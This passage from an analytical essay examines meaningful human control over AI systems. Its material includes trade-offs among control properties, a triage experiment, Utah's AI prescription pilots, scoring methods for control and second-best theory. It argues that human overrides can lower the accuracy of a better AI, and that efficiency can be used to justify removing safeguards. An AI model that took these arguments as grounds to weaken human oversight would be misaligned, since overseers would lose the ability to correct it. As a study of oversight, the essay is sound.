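Slowing an AI agent to the pace of its reviewers makes their approval more meaningful, but the work takes longer. Lost performance can itself reduce control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count safety and efficiency among the moral reasons that shape a car's moral operating domain. If people have a moral reason to want shorter journeys, a car slowed by too many safeguards does not respond to that reason, so it does worse on the tracking condition.

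This doesn't apply to all performance. In the Delft group's hiring case, the employer values the software partly because screening applicants used to take a long time and require extra staff. Saving those wages is a sound business reason, but hardly a moral reason that an applicant should accept for being misjudged. A delay in treating a sick patient is different, because the patient has a strong claim to have the system respond to the illness. A designer therefore has to ask who a safeguard would burden and whether that person's reason belongs in the moral operating domain, because otherwise efficiency could justify removing almost any safeguard.

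### Coverage, speed, labour and accuracy

The domain property mainly reduces coverage, because the system excludes cases that it could have handled. For example, a car that excludes wet roads is not much use in the Netherlands, where it rains often. Somebody else must also handle the excluded cases, and may handle them worse.

The authority property slows the system whenever a person must act before it can. The representation and traceability properties add reading time. When Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers the records behind an agent's request, decisions took about twice as long as with a short description. The authority property also adds labour costs because a supervisor has to be there even when nothing happens, as does the traceability property because people have to write, keep and check the records.

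An organisation can often reduce one of these drawbacks by accepting another. If approvals take too long, it can hire more reviewers and spend more on wages. Lost accuracy is harder to recover. The authority property reduces accuracy when a person overrules a system that was right, and a second reviewer with the same habits would probably overrule it too.

### Triage with too few beds

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) tests how the division of work between people and an AI agent affects both control and results. The experiment took place in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to ration care. Twenty-one people without medical training played a doctor in a simulated emergency unit. In each of four rounds, they received 16 fictional patients and had three intensive care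 beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. They followed a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines and used their own judgement where the guidelines gave no answer.

The rounds differed in who decided:

- The participant worked alone.
- The agent offered statistics and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant and the agent divided the patients between them.
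- The agent decided on every patient, using the guidelines and values that the participant had stated beforehand.

When the participant and the agent divided the patients, the agent returned some hard cases, in which patients' scores were nearly equal. It also alerted the participant when a shortage of beds forced it to offer less care than its rule required.

An ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience had judged in advance which decisions complied with the guidelines for each patient. By this standard, 54% of all decisions complied, largely because there were too few beds. Compliance was highest when the human and the agent divided the patients, and second highest when the agent gave advice. The autonomous agent did not do significantly better than people working alone. In a health model made up for the experiment, more patients also survived when the agent gave advice or shared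 the patients with the human than when it worked autonomously.

Survival also differed significantly between the two better arrangements. Dividing the patients produced better compliance with guidelines, but the test statistics suggest that advice saved more patients. If so, the choice between these designs depends on whether a hospital cares more about compliance or survival.

Participants always did the human-alone round first, so they had already practised on 16 patients before they worked with the agent. Some of the improvement over that round may have come from this practice. The comparisons among the other three arrangements are more reliable because participants did those in random order.

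Even so, the experiment used a crude agent. It gave each patient a score and assigned intensive care above one threshold, a ward bed above a lower one, and home treatment otherwise. When no bed of the right kind was free, it assigned the next level of care down. The rule did not account for patients who had not yet arrived.

Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants deliberately broke the guidelines for one patient to serve the group better. For example, they might send a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed for someone worse off. The researchers concede that their design cannot show whether participants did this or whether it helped. Any such decision would have counted as a violation, because the nurse whose judgements set the standard had assessed each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. The compliance score may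 therefore penalise the foresight that makes human judgement valuable here.

Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the four rounds, even though the agent made all the decisions in one of them. Only 19 people gave usable answers, so the test could have missed a real difference. Participants reported a lower moral burden in the round where the agent made all the decisions, and they liked that round least.

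The researchers also tested whether decisions followed each participant's stated views on patients' age, gender, marital status and profession. They found no relation in any round. Even the autonomous agent, which had those views built into its scores, averaged −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to having asked people about their values in the abstract. The experiment therefore shows that keeping people involved can improve results, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent tracked their personal moral reasons.

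### When people make a better system worse

The authority property is likely to reduce accuracy more when the AI is better than the person. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the papers, and expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

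That second result comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, which varied widely. Leaving out the outlying experiments only reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Peer review takes time, so many of these experiments probably used models weaker than current ones.

The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI combinations in that analysis beat both partners when the human was the better one (*g* = 0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall shortfall disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 result makes it less likely that this was because people were learning to work with AI.

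*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Some simple algebra shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of its right decisions that the person overturns, and *b* the share of its wrong decisions that the person corrects:

accuracy together = *p* − *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

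A reviewer who overturned 10% of the right decisions and corrected 12% of the wrong ones would reduce accuracy from 73% to 69%. These rates are invented, but they look quite respectable. Accuracy still falls because there are far more right decisions to overturn than wrong ones to correct.

The person improves accuracy only if *b*/*a* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. This ratio must exceed 19 if the AI is right 95% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. As the AI improves, the authority to overrule it therefore reduces accuracy more unless people become much more selective.

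This argument against human authority is weaker than it seems because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that acting on a wrong AI decision does 20 times as much harm as a needless override. At 95% accuracy, the required ratio then falls from 19 to 0.95, so even a person who overturned right and wrong decisions at the same rate would do slightly more good than harm. An emergency stop on a slow warehouse robot might be such a case, since a needless stop wastes a minute but failing to stop could kill someone. Results averaged over many kinds of task can't show whether human authority helps in cases like this.

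People may also do better with full authority over some cases than with a veto over all of them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when humans and AI divided the work. They treat this finding as exploratory because experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too. The triage participants likewise complied better when they and the agent divided the patients. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) examines how to divide moral decisions in firefighting.

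Dividing the work requires telling easy cases from hard ones in advance, which Van den Bosch and colleagues warn may be more difficult than it seems. A recruiter who reads only the applications that the software marks as borderline will never see those it misclassified with high confidence.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI that explained its output. But they measured this gain against people working alone, so the explanations may only have made people accept more advice, as in the used-car experiment.

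### Routine work and recovery from failure

Average accuracy can also hide how well people cope when the automation fails. If Bainbridge is right that skills deteriorate without use, a design can improve routine work while making recovery from failures worse. Keeping people more involved might then be worth some extra mistakes in routine work.

The following invented figures compare two designs over 10,000 decisions:

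| Design | Routine mistakes | Automation failures that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides with AI advice | 400 | 10 |
| AI decides and person supervises | 100 | 35 |

The first design makes 300 more routine mistakes but misses 25 fewer failures. As with failed handovers, harm matters as well as numbers, so the first design is better overall only if a missed failure does more than 12 times as much harm as a routine mistake.

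Good evidence about recovery is hard to get because failures are rare. If automation fails once in 200 decisions, a round of 16 patients has less than an 8% chance of containing a failure. Researchers therefore plant failures, as George and colleagues did, but this makes people more watchful than usual. An experiment without failures would favour the second design in the table and would not reveal its main weakness.

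In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, so asking operators how much control they feel is a poor substitute for measuring how quickly they react. A company would learn more by staging occasional unannounced failures in a simulator and timing the response.

George and colleagues recommend making it effortless for the driver to intervene. This sacrifices less performance than many other ways of improving recovery, since it could save time in an emergency without requiring the driver to do more of the routine work. But it does not help a driver who has not noticed the failure.

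### Loosening review in Utah

Utah is testing how much speed and labour a system can recover by reducing human review in stages. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions under physician oversight.

The pilot begins with a narrow domain. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves only adults, offers only treatments applied to the skin, and does not cover severe acne. It chooses from preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data, and cannot devise its own. These limits reduce coverage, because anyone who needs tablets or has severe acne must still see a doctor. But the short list of treatments limits how much harm a wrong choice can do, which makes it safer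 to reduce review later.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

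ASCO AI in Oncology describes the schedule slightly differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In both accounts, patients wait for a physician's approval only in the first stage. The app itself takes about 10 to 15 minutes.

The labour savings could be large. On ABC News' figures, 1,000 prescriptions would require 2,000 physician reviews in the first stage, 1,000 in the second and about 100 in the third, plus reviews of side effects and escalated cases. If 10 of the 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, the 10% sample would catch about one. Reports of side effects would reveal some of the others, but probably not a cream that did not work.

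For mild acne, this seems a reasonable trade-off. Most mistakes will be slow to do harm and easy to reverse, and patients can message a physician at any time. The physicians lose the chance to stop a prescription but mostly keep the ability to correct it. Unlike the driver of an automated car, they can also keep up their skills by treating other patients.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The written approval is a good forward link because officials must explicitly decide to reduce the review. With only 100 patients, the numerical targets are weaker safeguards. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If the treatment caused a serious adverse event in one patient in 500, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none among the first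 100.

The agreement rate also depends on how the company measures it. Physicians who review the AI's choice may agree with it more readily than if they chose a treatment themselves, much as developers approve a coding agent's requests out of habit. The same doubt applies to Nolla Health's report that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's earlier recommendations. For some patients, the physicians could write their own prescription before seeing the AI's. This would take more of their time but make the figure much more informative.

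A second Utah pilot saves the same kind of labour, but in a setting where mistakes could be more serious. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. In an April letter, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

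Drug Topics (2026) reported that in the later phases of this pilot, the AI will decide by itself, but a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber. Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for any problems. That gives patients somebody to turn to, although the health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that it is unclear whether the company will bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally does. A physician who has not considered a particular renewal can reasonably answer for agreeing to the arrangement, but not for a clinical judgement that only the AI made. The company saves time because no physician makes that judgement.

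## Whether meeting each property separately can weaken control overall

Once Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions by itself in a physician's name, an auditor who checks only for a responsible person will find one, even though that physician knew very little about the renewal and could do very little to change it. This is a problem for the claim that improving any of the four properties improves control overall.

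Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues change "tracking or tracing" to "tracking and tracing" when they repeat this claim in their closing discussion. The later version is a stronger claim, but it is easier to defend if it means improving all four properties together. Neither version justifies improving one property without checking the other three, because the improvement may damage another property, different people may satisfy different properties, or the properties may not all hold in the same situation.

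### A gain that costs another property

Suppose a carmaker adds ten exclusions to its cars' moral operating domain, such as streets outside schools at closing time, and sends them to every car overnight. The domain property improves because the limits are more explicit and the cars obey them. But drivers still remember the old limits and expect the car to keep driving where it now hands over control, so the representation property gets worse. The loss is temporary if drivers soon learn the new limits, but may be permanent if the limits change every month.

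The steering experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* suggested a similar trade-off, since more steering conflict went with drivers feeling less understood but, under shared control, more in control. Suryana goes further in a proposition published with the dissertation, claiming that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This is probably too strong, because people can also feel responsible out of habit or because they are legally responsible. But if a sense of danger matters at all, a display that accurately shows the driver a safe road could improve the representation property while weakening the forward link.

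### Different people for different properties

An employer could satisfy all four properties by assigning each to a different person, yet leave nobody with understanding, authority and responsibility together. A lawyer defines which applicants the hiring software may assess, an engineer understands how it scores speech, a recruiter has authority to overrule it, and a director signs a statement accepting responsibility. If a stammer lowers an applicant's score, the engineer could explain why but never sees the interview. The recruiter could overrule the score but doesn't know what caused it, and the director doesn't know that the software measures pauses.

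One published scoring method can miss this problem. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving*, describe an "evaluation cascade" for the tracing condition. Evaluators rate each person involved on a six-point scale for four aspects of control. They take the highest rating that anyone achieves for each aspect, and the lowest of those four figures becomes the final score. Some invented ratings, with 6 as the best, show what can happen:

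| Person | Operational control | Involvement | Understanding and using the system | Understanding of moral responsibility | Person's lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Engineer | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Manager | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Highest rating | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |

The cascade gives this system a perfect 6, although the best-placed individual, the operator, scores only 2. It takes the highest rating for each aspect, then the lowest of those ratings. The result can never be lower than the score found by taking each person's lowest rating and then choosing the highest of those. The cascade can therefore overstate how much control any one person has, but cannot understate it.

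The method's justification is that one person's perfect performance on an aspect may already guarantee control. This reasoning works for operating the vehicle, since the engineer doesn't need to be able to steer if the driver can. It is much weaker for understanding, because the engineer's knowledge helps the driver only if the driver receives it in time. The tracing condition also requires the same person to have both technical and moral understanding, so evaluators should consider each person's ratings for those two aspects together.

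Still, one person does not have to do everything. Under the theory, the people whose reasons a system tracks may or may not be the people who satisfy the tracing condition, and several people can have control to different degrees. Sharing control in this way is sensible because nobody understands every part of a modern car.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps to distinguish a working team from a scattered one. In this account, control requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity for the task; and parts whose goals serve those of the whole. A shepherd with a dog can control a herd without directly controlling every sheep. The employer would have such a loop if recruiters reported odd scores to the engineer and got an answer before the rejection letters went out.

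A working loop does not settle who is responsible. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) discusses tasks such as medical and judicial decisions, where the rules require an answerable person to sign off. The signature serves its purpose only if the signer can exercise control. The director would therefore need to know how the loop works and have the power to stop it, but would not need to review every interview.

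### Properties that never hold at the same time

Even if one driver has everything the properties require, that driver may not have it all on the same journey. In this invented example, each property holds in three of four situations:

| Situation | Domain | Representation | Authority | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city street | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the log overflows |
| Long motorway trip | Yes | Yes | No: the driver is drowsy | Yes |
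| Unlit road at night | Yes | No: the screen omits cyclists | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy rain | No: the car misses its limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A manufacturer could test the domain property in the city, the representation property on the motorway, the driver's ability at night and the logs in the rain, and pass all four tests even though the properties never hold at the same time.

If each of the four properties holds in a share *p* of situations, all four are certain to hold together in only 4*p* − 3 of them, or in none if that figure is negative. This guaranteed minimum is zero when *p* is 75%, 60% when *p* is 90%, and 96% when *p* is 99%. The true overlap may be much larger, because one cause, such as rain, can make several properties fail in the same situations, but testing each property separately can't establish how large it is.

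The situation also includes the person overseeing the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups what helps or hinders oversight under the system's technical design, the individual overseer and the environment. A car that passes a test with a rested driver may therefore still fail with a nurse driving home after a night shift.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, put related questions to a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control. Two warned against judging control from a single situation, since a person in full control can still make a mistake and a person without control can be lucky. Verhagen and colleagues recommend collecting results from several simulated tasks. That deals with luck, but evaluators also need to measure all the properties in each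 task.

### Minimum, mean and product

A team that has measured all four properties may want to combine the scores into one number, and the formula it chooses can decide which design looks better. Suppose design A scores 0.6 on every property, while design B scores 0.9 on three and 0.5 on the fourth. B looks better if the team averages the scores, but A looks better if the team uses each design's lowest score.

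| Scoring rule | Design A | Design B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (lowest score) | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean (average) | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Product (scores multiplied) | 0.13 | 0.36 | B |

The mean is hard to reconcile with the Delft group's view that each property is necessary. If B's fourth score fell to zero, its mean would be 0.675, still higher than A's, even though B would no longer be under meaningful human control. The minimum and the product would both correctly fall to zero.

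The product also fits the improvement claim best, because raising any score raises the product unless another score is zero. Under the minimum, raising B's strong scores from 0.9 to 1.0 leaves the overall score unchanged. But no sensible rule can guarantee the claim when improving one property weakens another. Suppose a change to A raises its representation score from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers its authority score from 0.6 to 0.35. The mean rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.61, but the product falls from 0.130 to 0.113 and the minimum falls from 0.60 to 0.35.

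The choice between minimum and product depends on whether strength in one property can make up for weakness in another. A driver who is well aware of the road can start to react earlier, which partly makes up for a slow takeover, so the product seems reasonable in that case. A perfect log doesn't help a driver who had no time to react, so the minimum describes that case better.

All of this assumes that the scores are meaningful. If evaluators graded the fourth property 30% more generously, A's score on it would rise to 0.78 and B's to 0.65. B would then have the higher minimum, 0.65 against 0.6, although neither design had changed. The product of the scores would still favour B by the same ratio, but multiplying scores requires a scale with a true zero, and it is hard to say what zero understanding of a car would be.

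The experts in the focus group preferred the simpler solution of looking at the individual scores because, as one of them pointed out, a single final score removes information. They also opposed a pass mark and said designers should aim for the highest score they can get. Looking at the individual scores is good advice, since a designer can learn more from the eight scores of A and B than from any summary of them. Aiming for the highest score is less helpful when raising one score lowers another, and a regulator still has to decide whether a car is good enough to sell.

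### What limited control in simulated firefighting

The same three researchers used the minimum in an experiment reported in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. They recruited 72 people, mostly aged 25 to 34, from their university and their personal contacts. Each participant supervised a simulated firefighting robot as it searched 14 offices for victims.

The robot estimated the moral sensitivity of each decision on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas that the researchers had fitted to ratings from 54 other people. For sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

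*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

Here *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 otherwise, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. In a dangerously hot building with 40 minutes left and the victim far from the source, *M* is 4.47.

Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous version left decisions that scored above 3.5 to the participant, including this rescue. In practice, these were about 71% of decisions. The more autonomous version left only those above 5.0 to the participant, about 19% in practice, and would have decided on this rescue itself. Participants could always take a decision back from the robot or hand one over to it.

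The control score combined five measures: (a) how much control participants felt they had, (b) their awareness of the situation, (c) their understanding of the robot, (d) how often they intervened correctly, and (e) their sense of moral responsibility. The researchers combined them in stages:

min(min(min(*a*, *b*), min(*c*, *d*)), *e*)

The stages don't affect the result, which is the lowest of the five values. All five came from the same person in the same task, so the score could not combine one person's understanding with another's authority, which the original cascade can do.

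Participants scored higher with the less autonomous robot, 50.6% against 46.9%. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that scores typically varied by 10 to 12 points from person to person. The researchers detected no effect on the share of victims rescued, but most participants rescued every victim and none rescued fewer than 82%, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

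The measure that most often determined the score was understanding of the robot, in 39% of cases. Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the two robots, although one gave them almost four times as many decisions as the other.

The weakest measure also shifted with the robot's autonomy:

| Measure that set the score | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | 26% | 12% |
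| Correct interventions | 1% | 19% |

With the more autonomous robot, participants often failed to step in, taking back only 27% of the decisions that the researchers thought a person should make. With the less autonomous robot, low felt control limited the score more often, which the researchers attribute to the mental effort of making more decisions. That would be a real drawback of giving people more authority. But this comparison shows only which measure was lowest. Felt control may have been lowest more often simply because correct interventions had improved.

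The scoring also made the less autonomous robot look better. The researchers set the correct dividing line at 4.2, where ratings suggested people would become uncomfortable with a robot deciding. The less autonomous robot passed on every decision above 3.5, so a participant who never intervened got full marks for correct interventions. With the more autonomous robot, the same participant lost marks for every decision between 4.2 and 5.0. Part of the measured gain in human control therefore required no action from the participant, although it is reasonable to credit a design that makes the right behaviour easy.

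The researchers also varied what the robot explained when it allocated a decision. One group saw no extra information, another saw how much each feature contributed to the sensitivity estimate, and a third saw the possible consequences of each option. People who saw consequences took back more decisions, especially sensitive ones that the more autonomous robot had kept, but explanations had no significant effect on the control score (*p* = 0.17).

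This is partly because the score is the minimum of its measures. Better interventions raise it only when interventions are the weakest measure, which was true in 10% of cases. In the group that saw consequences, interventions were the weakest measure less often than in the other groups, and felt control was the weakest more often. With the less autonomous robot, the scoring counted taking back a decision as a mistake, because that robot kept only decisions below the line. The explanations may therefore have made people more willing to take responsibility without changing the score.

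Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes the method, combined with asking people for the reasons behind their results, as a way to measure traceability. The method does not measure tracking, so a robot could score well while responding badly to its supervisor's moral reasons. A higher score is therefore evidence of better tracing but not, by itself, of more meaningful human control.

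### The theory of the second best

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their "general theory of second best". They proved that if one of the conditions for an ideal economic outcome cannot be met, it is generally no longer best to meet the others. For example, a monopoly that pollutes may charge high prices and so produce less, which limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly removes one fault, but if the government cannot tax the pollution, the harm from added pollution may outweigh the benefit of lower prices.

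Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the theorem applies far beyond economics, but only where a goal combines several criteria and people are limited in how far they can achieve them all at once. Under those conditions, if something upsets the ideal balance between two of the criteria, keeping to the ideal for the rest may no longer be best. A simple cap on one criterion does not have this effect.

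Wiens illustrates this with a society whose value is the product of its freedom, equality and security. Ideally, freedom is about 0.67 and the other two are about 0.76 each. If equality can't exceed 0.6, the best response is to raise security to 0.96 and keep freedom unchanged, which is roughly the common-sense answer.

The example of an upset balance is less successful. Wiens fixes the wrong ratio of freedom to security and then shows that the ideal ratio of freedom to equality is no longer desirable, "even if nothing prevents us" from achieving it. But in this model both ideal ratios reduce to the same equation,

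*f* = 2*e*²*s*²

where *f*, *e* and *s* stand for freedom, equality and security. Breaking one ratio therefore breaks the other automatically. This is a flaw in the illustration and doesn't affect Lipsey and Lancaster's proof.

Many limits on human control are caps, such as the limit on how fast a driver can react. Suppose a design team can distribute 2.4 points among the four properties, and overall control is measured by multiplying the four scores. The best choice is 0.6 for each, which gives 0.130. If the authority property can't exceed 0.3, the team should raise each of the others to 0.7, which gives 0.103, compared with 0.065 if it leaves them at 0.6. The usual advice to improve whatever one still can is therefore correct in this case. If overall control were measured by the lowest score instead, it would stay at 0.3 even after the team raised the other three.

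The theory is more useful for the rule on ability, authority and responsibility, because that rule concerns a balance. Suppose that all three are 0.7 in a good design, but the law then requires that the driver can always override the car, as it did for the HAVEit project. Authority rises to 1.0, while the driver's ability in an emergency is only 0.4. Holding the driver fully responsible would match responsibility to authority, but it would be unfair. It would be better to set responsibility at 0.4, in line with the driver's ability, because responsibility should match authority only when authority matches ability.

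*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article first published in the *Cato Journal*, dismisses the theory as useful for blackboard demonstrations but unable to advance the analysis of public issues. This is too harsh, because a blackboard demonstration can refute the assumption that removing a fault always helps. But the theory doesn't show which improvements to human control will backfire, or how often, so designers need evidence about particular systems.

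### Safety as a property of the whole system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations, because accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended. In the 737 MAX, a test of one MCAS command and one pilot response would have looked fine, because the danger came from repeated commands adding up.

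*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on Leveson's work to make the same argument about human control. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. For example, a hospital may be free to switch off its triage software, and an inspection of the software alone would find that the off switch works, but the hospital may no longer employ enough staff to do the work by hand.

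On this view, separate tests are useful for rejecting bad designs early, before testing people and software together, which takes more work. If each property is necessary, a system that fails any one of the four tests is not under meaningful human control, although passing all four doesn't establish that it is.

The comparison with safety is weaker for responsibility. Hundreds of small precautions can make a warehouse safe even if nobody understands all of them, but tracing requires someone with the right understanding. A company could therefore show that its whole system is safe and still have a responsibility gap, so a test of the whole system also has to establish who could answer for it.

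### Situated judgment and design for emergence

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They write that deciding how much of each property is enough would generally require "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis", meaning a close study of the particular people, tasks and setting. They also argue that designers and regulators cannot specify every interaction from above, so designers should "design for emergence" by arranging the social, physical and technical conditions so that good behaviour is likely to develop. In hiring, this might mean giving recruiters time to discuss odd scores with the engineer and the right to suspend the software, rather than writing a rule for every odd score.

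This is a good reply to anyone who wants a single formula for control, and it fits the engineers' view well. But it undermines the group's own claim about improvement, because if control emerges from interactions, nobody can promise that improving one part will improve the whole. Bad habits, such as approving a coding agent's prompts without reading them, also emerge from interactions. "Situated analysis" is also vague enough that a manufacturer could use it to defend almost any result.

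It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that improving one property improves control if, in the same situations, the other three do not get worse and the people involved can act in time on what each of them knows. Designers can test this by measuring all four properties before and after a change. The carmaker that added ten exclusions overnight would need to check that its cars obey the new limits and that, on the same roads, drivers know where the car will now hand over control, can take over when it does, and understand what they are then responsible for.

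## Choosing between properties when a design cannot meet them all

Suppose those measurements show that the cars obey their new limits but that drivers no longer know where they will have to take over. The carmaker must then decide whether the gain is worth the loss. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not explain how to choose, although they settle two points. Since they consider each property necessary, no design may give one up completely. They also want people to remain free to decide that an AI agent is unacceptable in some contexts. A procedure that respects both points could have six steps:

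1. Name the conflict and the people it affects.
2. Look for a redesign that removes it.
3. Set a floor, or minimum, for each property.
4. Rank or weigh the properties to choose among the designs that meet the floors.
5. Test the properties together in the same situations.
6. Decline to deploy the system if it cannot meet a floor.

It matters when a team sets the minimum acceptable level for each property. If it weighs the properties against each other first, it may trade one away before anyone has asked how little of it is tolerable. If it waits until after testing, it will probably set the minimums just below whatever its design achieved.

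### Finding the conflict and designing it away

The operator is usually easy to identify, but the other people affected may not be. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) provides a map for finding them. It starts with the technology and its user at the centre and moves outward to designers, trainers and the surroundings, then to regulators and society. A team works through the map and notes how each group can influence the system, either while it runs or later by changing its design, training or rules.

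The framework has nine principles. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions, and the others include involving a broad range of stakeholders, making roles clear when people and machines share control, and building in redundancy. Calvert sorts the principles into five categories but does not rank them or give a rule for conflicts between them. The closest thing to a rule is a remark that designers should consider redundancy in light of the consequences of losing control and how acceptable those would be. The framework is therefore most useful for the first step.

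For the second step, a team can vary how much the system does alone from one situation to another, which researchers call variable autonomy. Calvert describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons. Under "boxed" autonomy, a person keeps the system within preset limits. Under "denied" autonomy, a person controls every critical event, and under "supervised" autonomy, people monitor the system throughout and intervene when necessary. One system can combine these policies. For example, a car might drive itself inside a mapped area but leave any decision to cross a double line to the driver.

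A team can also change when people exercise control. In military AI, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. Four of their patterns differ in what people must know:

| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need |
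|---|---|---|
| Real-time | An operator responds to events as they happen | Awareness of the current situation |
| Distributed real-time | Several operators do this together | Awareness that is complete when the team combines it |
| Prior | A person gives precise instructions in advance | Foresight of every morally important situation |
| Goal-based | A person sets a goal and the machine chooses its actions | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals |

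Prior control helps an operator who would have too little time to react, but it needs a predictable environment. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a drone instructed to photograph a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. If it meets an unforeseen funeral procession, the operator may no longer have meaningful control. Moving from real-time to prior control therefore demands less of the operator's reactions but makes the domain property harder to meet. The move is worthwhile only where people can foresee events better than they can react to them.

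### Trade-offs as a sign of missing control

A more ambitious idea is that many trade-offs arise because control is missing elsewhere in the wider system. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, develop it for city streets that automated cars share with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They start from three strategies for preventing accidents. Cars can imitate human drivers, including their habit of bending traffic rules. People can adapt to the cars, for example by wearing devices that buzz to warn of danger. Or the cars can hand control to their drivers in difficult situations.

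Each strategy has drawbacks. Imitation puts carmakers in the place of legislators, because carmakers decide which laws their cars will break. Adaptation restricts people's freedom and privacy, and burdens pedestrians who never chose to have automated cars around them. Handovers bring back the problem of inattentive drivers. Ethicists of design use the term "moral overload" for situations like this, in which several obligations apply and nobody can fulfil them all at once.

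Mecacci and colleagues attribute these costs partly to control that is missing or held by the wrong people, and suggest a way to redistribute it at a zebra crossing. They arrange the parties in four levels, with pedestrians at the bottom, then drivers and passengers, then designers, then public authorities and society. The system responds to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above it. A car therefore stops for a pedestrian who crosses lawfully, even if its driver wants to carry on. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to block traffic, priority passes to the driver, who may honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian. Society's concern for safety still prevents the car from hitting the pedestrian.

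Describing a trade-off as missing control is useful because it makes a team look beyond the operator for a remedy. A driver may have too few seconds to react because the carmaker chose to sound the alarm late, which the carmaker can change. But there may be no remedy, and the team may still have to choose. The rule takes control from the driver in the first case and from the pedestrian in the second, and the car must be able to tell an obstructive pedestrian from a slow one. Mecacci and colleagues concede that some harmful effects will remain and that their theory does not determine which values should come first.

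### Floors, rankings and weights

A floor is a minimum that a design must reach on one property, however well it does on the others. The best argument for floors is that they can rule out every design, whereas a ranking or a weighted score always produces a winner, even if all the candidates are bad. Floors also follow naturally from the Delft group's view that each property is necessary, since a design with almost none of a property is hardly better than one with none.

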